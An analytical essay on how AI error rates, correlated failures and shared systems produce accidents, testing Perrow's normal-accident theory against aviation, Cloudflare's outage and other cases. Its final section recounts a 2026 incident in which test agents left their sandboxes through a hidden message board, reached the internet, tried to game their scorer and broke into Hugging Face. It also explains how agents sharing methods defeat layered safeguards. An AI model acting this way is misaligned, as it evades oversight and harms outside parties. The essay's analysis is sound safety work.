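The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things as failures. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli would count "I don't know" as a failure whenever a correct answer exists, but Kalai and colleagues wouldn't. Which definition is right depends on the use. Someone looking up a museum's opening date loses little if the search engine returns "I don't know". But a payment has to be approved or declined, so when an automated screener abstains, somebody else must decide. If the screener passed 1% of a billion payments to human clerks who are right 99% of the time, the clerks would have to examine 10 million payments and would get 100,000 wrong.

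A model also has to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Newer models were no better at this than older ones on one of Princeton's two agent benchmarks, so many confident errors would probably remain. Kalai and colleagues have shown that a model can in principle avoid inventing answers, but this doesn't bring the error rate of a system that must act close to zero.

### Many small errors and one large one

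*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for managing the risks of very capable AI, distinguishes mistakes, where an AI causes harm without realising it, from misuse, where a person uses an AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI knowingly does something its developers didn't want. One of its examples of a mistake is an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. DeepMind expects mistakes to become less common as systems become more capable and considers severe harm from them comparatively unlikely.

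The first expectation has good support. The share of overviews that were wrong fell from 15% to 9% in Oumi's tests, and agents now finish tasks that they would have failed a year or two ago. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If Google shows two-thirds more overviews after that fall, the number of wrong ones stays the same, and Xu and colleagues report that Google extended the feature from seven countries in 2024 to 229 by 2025. Likewise, if an agent's time horizon doubles and its users give it tasks twice as long, it will fail just as often as before, and each failure will waste twice as much work.

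DeepMind's second expectation is also reasonable as a comparison. A person who wants to cause a disaster looks for the most damaging action, and a misaligned AI might do the same, whereas mistakes have no target and most are harmless. But being less likely than sabotage to cause a disaster is a low standard for the mistakes of a system that makes billions of decisions.

If a share *s* of failures do serious damage, the chance of a large mistake on any one use is *p* × *s*, which is the *q* of the original argument. Better models lower *p*. But *s* depends mostly on what people let the system control, and it tends to rise when they trust the system enough to put it in charge of a power grid. If *p* falls tenfold while *s* rises a hundredfold, large mistakes become ten times more common, even though every published accuracy score has improved.

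Small errors can also add up to a large one if they share a cause and affect the same budget or the same group of people, as Robodebt's did. Most wrong overviews don't add up in this way. Almost no harm is done if a million people think a museum opened a year later than it did, but one person who takes ten times the safe dose of a medicine may die.

At 7 million wrong answers an hour, serious harm would occur about once every six days if one wrong answer in a billion caused it, and 7,000 times an hour if one in a thousand did. We can't estimate the actual rate from Oumi's 137 wrong answers, because they were answers to trivia questions and Oumi had no reason to record the effects of believing them.

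## How one fault can affect many users at once

When many organisations rely on the same system, one fault can stop them all on the same day. Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with its own payment screener, and each screener is down one day in 1,000. If the outages are independent, three or more banks are down on the same day only about once in 18 years, and a shopper whose card fails can usually pay with a card from another bank. Now suppose all 100 banks rent the same screener, which is also down one day in 1,000. Each bank loses as many days as before, but about once every three years nobody in the country can pay by card.

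When one shared fault causes several components or users to fail at once, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. It probably does more harm than the same number of separate outages, because people cope with one bank's outage by relying on other banks.

### Backups that fail together

The value of a backup depends almost entirely on whether it fails independently of the main system. Suppose a bank runs two screening computers, and payments stop only if both fail. Each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses.

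Now suppose 5% of each computer's failures have a cause that also stops the other, such as a faulty update sent to both. If *p* is each computer's failure rate and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

chance that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The second is less than one in a million and hardly matters. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as the bank expects. A third computer that receives the same updates would shrink the second term to almost nothing but would not change the first.

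A common share far below 5% can still matter. With these computers, the two terms are equal when one failure in 1,000 has a common cause. For computers that fail once in a million uses, the terms are equal when one failure in a million has a common cause.

### Programs written separately

The bank could try to avoid shared faults by having a different team write each computer's software. In this method, called *N-version programming*, the teams work from the same specification, their programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The calculations behind the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

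*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million.

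Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Having the same teachers doesn't explain this, because the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. For example, some students used an angle to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37.

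Programs written by people who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because those people can find the same things hard. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

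The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be useful. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

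Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding systems, asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust, and kept the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The researchers trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought the specification was not to blame.

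Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, averaged over all 17,296 possible trios. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times. Although 11,844 trios never failed, the remaining trios averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. If two programs in a trio have the same bug, their wrong answer becomes the majority answer.

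### Language models that make the same mistakes

Some organisations use one language model to check another, or ask several and take the most common answer. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether they do, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | If they picked a wrong answer at random |
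|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to mark the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the marking model had made the same mistake.

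Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model improves, which could explain part of the agreement among accurate models.

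A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones probably explains some of the gap between the majority and the best model. A user can't know which model is best until somebody has marked the answers.

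Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than the correlations between pairs would predict. All 15 failed on only 22 questions across the paper's two question sets, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

Correlation also limits what an organisation gains by adding more models. If *n* forecasters are equally good and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

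equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a thousand copies would be equivalent to less than 1.5.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

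Correlated decisions can also affect the same people. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, much as farmers may all plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse even when no algorithm malfunctions.

In one model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. If both use the shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the next one, so one error can affect both. An independent ranking would give the second firm a fresh chance to spot a good candidate. Under certain conditions, each firm does best for itself by using the shared ranking, but together they hire worse candidates than if both had used their own rankings.

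The loss in their examples is small, about 4% in one with three candidates and less than 1% in one with three firms. A shared ranking that is much more accurate than the private ones leaves both firms better off.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides the number of people whom every system fails by the number expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect 1% of applicants to be wrongly rejected by both. If both lenders wrongly reject the same 4%, the ratio is 4.

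In tests on credit and census records, systems trained on the same people's records generally had a higher ratio than systems trained on different people's records, although their error rates were nearly identical. A regulator who checked only each lender's accuracy would miss the difference. The results for sharing a large pretrained model were mixed. In the image tests, systems built on a shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch.

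Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scored people on how they played a set of online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

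The vendor kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so one poor result could count against someone for most of a year. Some of the 4% may have another explanation, because people who find a job stop applying, so those who reach ten applications have probably had more rejections than most. To avoid this problem, the researchers simulated how the vendor's models would have judged people for positions they hadn't applied for. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

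Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whichever algorithms the firms use. A candidate the first firm passes over may be the next firm's top choice, because the people ranked above her have already taken jobs. They also think discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

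Simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest that similar hiring decisions across firms can both hurt and help applicants. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, only 0.3% would have been left out. But in simulations where each firm had one job to fill, workers got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highly had several offers to choose from.

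Hedden and Raghavan's argument works for jobs because the number of jobs is limited. It doesn't carry over to medical diagnoses, since one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another patient from getting one. If every hospital's model misses the same tumour, a second opinion won't find it, and no other patient benefits.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. It uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a *feature file*, which lists the traits to examine. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

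In an account published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers had changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, which let users see more of its tables. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which part of the database to search, so it began returning duplicate rows. These pushed the file past the traffic software's limit of 200 features, which had seemed ample for a model that used about 60. The software crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw only an error page. Within minutes, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, saw errors from a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks.

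At first the change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 had replaced the bad one with an earlier version. Most traffic recovered, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

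Having many machines didn't help, because they all received the same file before anyone could intervene. This is an example of what Perrow called tight coupling. Testing the bot detector's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the software that built its feature file.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software. It didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people.

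A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar failure in July 2024. It crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

### When a shared system is better

Cloudflare's outage also shows the main advantage of a shared system. Its engineers replaced one file, and websites came back without their owners repairing anything. If each site had run its own bot detector, each owner would have had to find and fix its faults. A large vendor can also do more testing than most of its customers can, and it learns about rare faults sooner because more people run into them.

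Cloudflare says that no other outage had stopped most of its core traffic in more than six years. Three hours of downtime in six years is 99.994% availability, counting only outages of that size. Many small companies would struggle to match that with their own equipment. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks later, on 5 December.

Repairing a shared system isn't always so easy. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed couldn't start up well enough to receive the corrected version, so staff had to fix them by hand.

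Whether sharing a system is better depends on how much more reliable the shared system is, and how much worse it is for everyone to fail at once. Suppose the 100 banks' shared screener is down one day in 10,000, while separate screeners would each be down one day in 1,000. Sharing cuts the total days lost across the banks by a factor of ten. If a day without any card payments does five times as much harm as 100 separate one-bank outages, sharing is still better. If it does 20 times as much, because people can't buy food or fuel, the country is better off with separate screeners.

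This calculation assumes that the separate screeners fail independently. If all 100 were trained on the same fraud records, they might still fail together. Buying from different suppliers is therefore weak evidence of independence. To check for it, the banks would need to compare the screeners' mistakes.

Separate systems can also make hidden faults easier to find. If two screeners disagree about a payment, at least one is wrong, and the bank has a reason to investigate. Cloudflare's automated tests detected its outage within three minutes because websites had stopped working. But a shared screener that wrongly declined the same few customers at every bank could continue for years, since no bank would see a different answer.

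## Whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable

Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will produce accidents like Cloudflare's outage no matter how well people run them. Whether he was right depends a good deal on the meaning of "inevitable", which people in this debate use in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

An accident may be inevitable in the sense that it is *certain given unlimited time*, which is true whenever the risk stays constant. If a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one over a century is 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty over longer periods. The same is true of any event with a constant risk, including a meteorite hitting the plant, so knowing that an accident is inevitable in this sense doesn't help the neighbours decide whether to move.

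An accident isn't certain, even over unlimited time, if the risk falls quickly enough. If the plant's risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the chance of an accident is only about 2% even if the plant runs forever. If the risk falls more slowly, from 1% in the first year to half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, an accident is certain eventually. But after 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, its probability would still be only about 21%.

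An accident may instead be *impossible to design away*, meaning no engineer or manager can remove the risk while keeping the system working. This is closer to what Perrow meant. It is a much stronger claim, and one successful redesign could refute it.

Finally, an accident may be *likely within a stated period*, such as the next 20 years. Insurers and regulators need to know this likelihood, which depends on both the risk per use and the amount of use. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident this year, and the company gives them 50% more work every year. If its engineers cut the risk per task by 40% a year, the total risk shrinks by 10% a year, and the chance that an accident ever happens is just under 10%. If they cut the risk per task by only 20% a year, the total risk grows by 20% a year, and the chance of an accident within 20 years is about 85%.

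In both cases, the engineers make every task safer each year, so the practical dispute is over whether the risk per use falls faster than use grows.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and the design can all fail, so engineers add alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way nobody foresaw and get past these safeguards.

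Perrow sorts systems by two properties that make this dangerous. The first is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts of the system can affect one another in unexpected ways. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The second property is *tight coupling*, which lets a failure spread before anyone can intervene.

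| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow expects *normal accidents*, which he also calls system accidents, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, so nobody can stop the water once it breaks, but it is simple enough for engineers to understand what failed. A university is complex, but its coupling is loose enough that it can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. By "normal" Perrow means that the accident comes from the nature of the system, and he expects such accidents to be rare. Most accidents happen because a component simply fails, and he considers those preventable.

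The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

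The failed safety device illustrates why he doubts that adding safeguards will solve the problem. Each one adds parts that can fail or interact, and it may encourage people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example. NASA launched it on a freezing morning in 1986 partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal as a backup. The first seal's failure led the second to fail, and all seven astronauts died.

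Suppose a new safeguard halves a plant's 1% yearly risk of an accident but adds 0.1% through its own faults, for a total of 0.6%. If the managers then feel safe enough to run the plant at a pace that doubles this risk, it rises to 1.2%, which is higher than it was without the safeguard.

Perrow wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled. The last option means he didn't think accidents were inevitable under every design. He writes that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become less so, and that nuclear power may eventually follow. He objects to dangerous designs that owners keep because more forgiving ones would be less efficient.

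The evidence that even a well-run system must have accidents is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Perrow concedes that the company at Three Mile Island didn't appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that the staff had spent years handling small faults with improvised workarounds, often without reporting them. The case therefore doesn't show that a careful company would have had the same accident.

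MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that later disasters, namely Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, bore out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". Perrow disagrees. He writes that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes and all four were clearly avoidable. If he is right, some of the worst industrial disasters of the 1980s happened because people left problems unfixed. That is a reason to expect more disasters, but it doesn't prove that nobody can prevent them.

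### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Their work, partly a reply to him, covered aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power and the electricity grid. Roberts suggested counting the times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but didn't. If there were tens of thousands, the organisation counted as a *high-reliability organisation*.

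Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later summarised what such organisations have in common: staff worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, practise recovering from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision.

The last habit addresses a dilemma that Perrow thought might have no solution. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from managers at the top, who can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the people nearest the fault, who are the only ones likely to understand it. But the book *Organizing for Reliability* describes organisations that use different authority structures in normal, busy and emergency periods. An aircraft carrier can be hierarchical on most days and still let a junior sailor stop a landing.

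But a clean record is weak evidence that these habits work. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, and none does anything special to prevent one. After 30 years, about 74 of them will still have a clean record. A researcher who visited only those 74 would find some shared habits and might credit them for the record. Perrow similarly criticises accident investigators, who find two suspicious conditions at a wrecked plant and blame them without checking how many other plants had the same conditions but no accident.

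In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and the military organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, because groups within them were protecting their own interests.

Perrow reports a conclusion that favours his own view, but the evidence can support a different one. Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's collection of near misses but point out that readers can treat it as proof of either good luck or good defences. When they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Counting near misses won't settle the matter unless we also know how many safeguards were still working each time, because a near miss stopped by the first of six safeguards is reassuring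 and one stopped only by the sixth is not.

### Vague terms, and reliability without safety

Leveson, who also ran the experiment on separately written programs, thinks both camps argue from poorly defined terms. She and her colleagues write that if complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, the industries Perrow rates as highly complex and tightly coupled should have the worst records, but nuclear weapons and airliners don't. They also cite the poor records of oil refineries and chemical plants, which they treat as manufacturing, a low-risk category for Perrow. But Perrow classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, so this example counts against their argument.

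Their other objections are stronger. The table mixes industries with very different hazards. A teddy-bear factory could be as complex as a refinery, but little in it could explode. The table also gives each industry a single rating, although engineers can build reactors or aircraft with more or less coupling. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he may have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular to that extent.

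High-reliability researchers presented air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that works safely. Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with few connections between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Its safety record therefore doesn't refute Perrow, because he recommends this kind of redesign.

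Both camps also tend to confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers specified, but the specification may be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On two flights the sensor data were wrong, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. Conversely, a machine that shuts itself down at every odd reading is unreliable but may be very safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that many approaches to AI equate better performance with safety.

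Leveson and colleagues conclude that accidents are neither normal nor abnormal for an industry as a whole, because the risk depends on each system's design and on what people don't yet know about it. I find this more convincing than either theory, and it means that the frequency of accidents has to be measured separately for each system.

### Commercial aviation

Airliners are the best-known challenge to Perrow's theory. He classed them as complex and tightly coupled. A crash can kill hundreds of people, and airlines run tens of millions of flights a year. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book for people who work on patient safety, takes him to mean that a major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to prevent it. On that reading, crashes should have become more common as air traffic grew.

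Commercial aircraft crashes have instead decreased over time, according to Leveson and colleagues, who describe the accident rate as remarkably low. Since airlines also fly far more than they did in the 1970s, the risk per flight must have fallen faster than the number of flights grew. An industry can therefore expand for decades without large accidents becoming more frequent.

Perrow's theory can explain part of aviation's improved safety record. He notes that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that new separation rules loosened the coupling in air traffic control. But if he reclassifies a system as more linear or more loosely coupled whenever its record improves, no safety record could count against his theory. Aviation is better evidence that engineers can change how dangerous a complex system is without changing the job it does.

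The two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, came after decades of progress in aviation safety, so that progress doesn't show that accidents can be eliminated. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing gave MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, more authority during development while making it depend on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US regulator was supposed to oversee, and managers at the regulator overruled engineers who raised concerns. Someone could have fixed each of these weaknesses before the aircraft carried passengers.

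AI developers can't assume that their systems will become safer the way aircraft did. Aircraft designs change slowly, so what investigators learn from one crash applies to thousands of similar aircraft for years. As Barkett and colleagues point out, Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when the MAX was certified, while none of the leading AI laboratories is much more than a decade old. Some laboratories replace their best model within months, before anyone has seen its rarest failures.

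### From power plants to AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) applied the high-reliability view to AI. He argued that in dangerous uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible.

His example is face recognition by the South Wales Police. At 15 public events, the system helped catch 234 wanted people but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check every alarm could still use the system safely, but the same software in a body camera would be unsafe for an officer facing a gunman, who would have no time to check.

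Dietterich also suggests that AI systems should monitor staff for overconfidence and halt operations when they detect it. This proposal is open to Perrow's objection because it adds another complicated safeguard that could fail or misread the situation.

Other writers start from Perrow's work. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* summarises an argument by researchers at Stanford University and the University of Milan. The researchers consider language models complex because the models have billions of parameters, the numbers learned in training. But the models were only loosely coupled to other systems until OpenAI began supporting plug-ins, which connect them to other software.

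The point about plug-ins is good, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity in Perrow's sense, which concerns unexpected interactions between the parts of a whole system. A model that can move money between banks has many more ways to set off a chain of failures than a much larger one that drafts letters for a clerk to read.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) claims more broadly that AI belongs to a class of complex systems, including insect colonies, cities and financial markets, that are prone to rare but large cascades of failure. These systems have such different records of collapse that belonging to the class reveals little about how often any one of them will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a better standard by requiring anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system to explain which interactions could cause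 an accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

Enough is known about an accident in July 2026 to try this. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most of the agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have.

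OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared service that supplied their software, and also found ways onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

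Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

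Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents tried to fool the automatic scorer instead, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

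Much of this resembles a normal accident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls it one, and OpenAI's technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Impossible tasks, very persistent agents, a shared service and previously unknown security flaws contributed. The attack surprised even one of its specialist investigators, who wrote about it in an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

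The timeline in OpenAI's two accounts is harder to fit to the theory.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the board. They advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5–6 July | After the shared service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, and closed the gaps they had found |
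| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents rebuilt the message board and got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its connection to the break-in |

The leaders who handled the crash in early July didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version available in July might have done worse.

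### An unforeseen interaction or a known weakness?

In Perrow's purest case, nobody does anything seriously wrong and events move too fast for anyone to stop them. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account published the same day it wrote "should have". Perrow excluded the Challenger disaster from his theory because people had made large, avoidable mistakes, and the same reasoning would exclude this incident.

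There are two reasons to be careful here. First, warnings look clearer in hindsight, so judging the 27 June decision fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Second, a known fault can still be part of an unforeseen combination. Perrow regards Three Mile Island as a normal accident even though three of its four failures had happened before.

OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without predicting it. Once its staff knew that supposedly isolated agents had reached the internet, they had enough reason to stop the tests until they understood how. The general danger was already known. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants rehearsed a loss of control at an AI laboratory. METR had also documented dozens of incidents in which agents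 misbehaved at major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The route the agents took was probably unforeseeable, but the weakness that let them out was known and had not been fixed. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI's account is fairly credible on this point because it is unflattering to the company.

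Barkett and colleagues offer an explanation that fits better than Perrow's, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*. People break a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to accept the breach. NASA did this with damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights. At OpenAI, agents had used the message board for weeks without causing a disaster. But a simple misjudgment on 27 June would also explain the decision to let the test continue. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases from famous disasters, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

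The incident also differs from Perrow's examples, in which valves and seals fail together by chance. AI agents are more dangerous because they can search for a combination of failures. Suppose an agent must get past two safeguards, each of which stops 99 of every 100 attempts. If it has to beat both in a single attempt, it will succeed once in 10,000 attempts on average. If agents can tell one another how to beat the first safeguard, they need only about 200 attempts, 100 to find that method and 100 to beat the second. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so counting the whole test as one use would greatly understate how many chances they had to get past the safeguards.

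The risk can also grow when the procedure stays the same. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that what OpenAI was doing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years. In his view, the models had since become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. A laboratory that runs the same test for ten years learns less about how it can fail than an airline that flies the same aircraft for ten years, because the laboratory is testing a different system each time.

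Better design may still prevent such accidents. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during these tests, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own measurement on one kind of test, but it suggests that the surrounding design has a large effect. OpenAI has also begun to isolate its sandboxes more strictly and restrict their internet access, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling.

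The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that such accidents will continue and argues that society should welcome them when it can work out what happened. Its example is the Morris worm, a student's program that got out of control in 1988 and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock led to the first computer emergency response team. Perrow wanted people to redesign or abandon dangerous systems, but the foundation replies that people may reasonably consider an occasional accident less harmful than either option.

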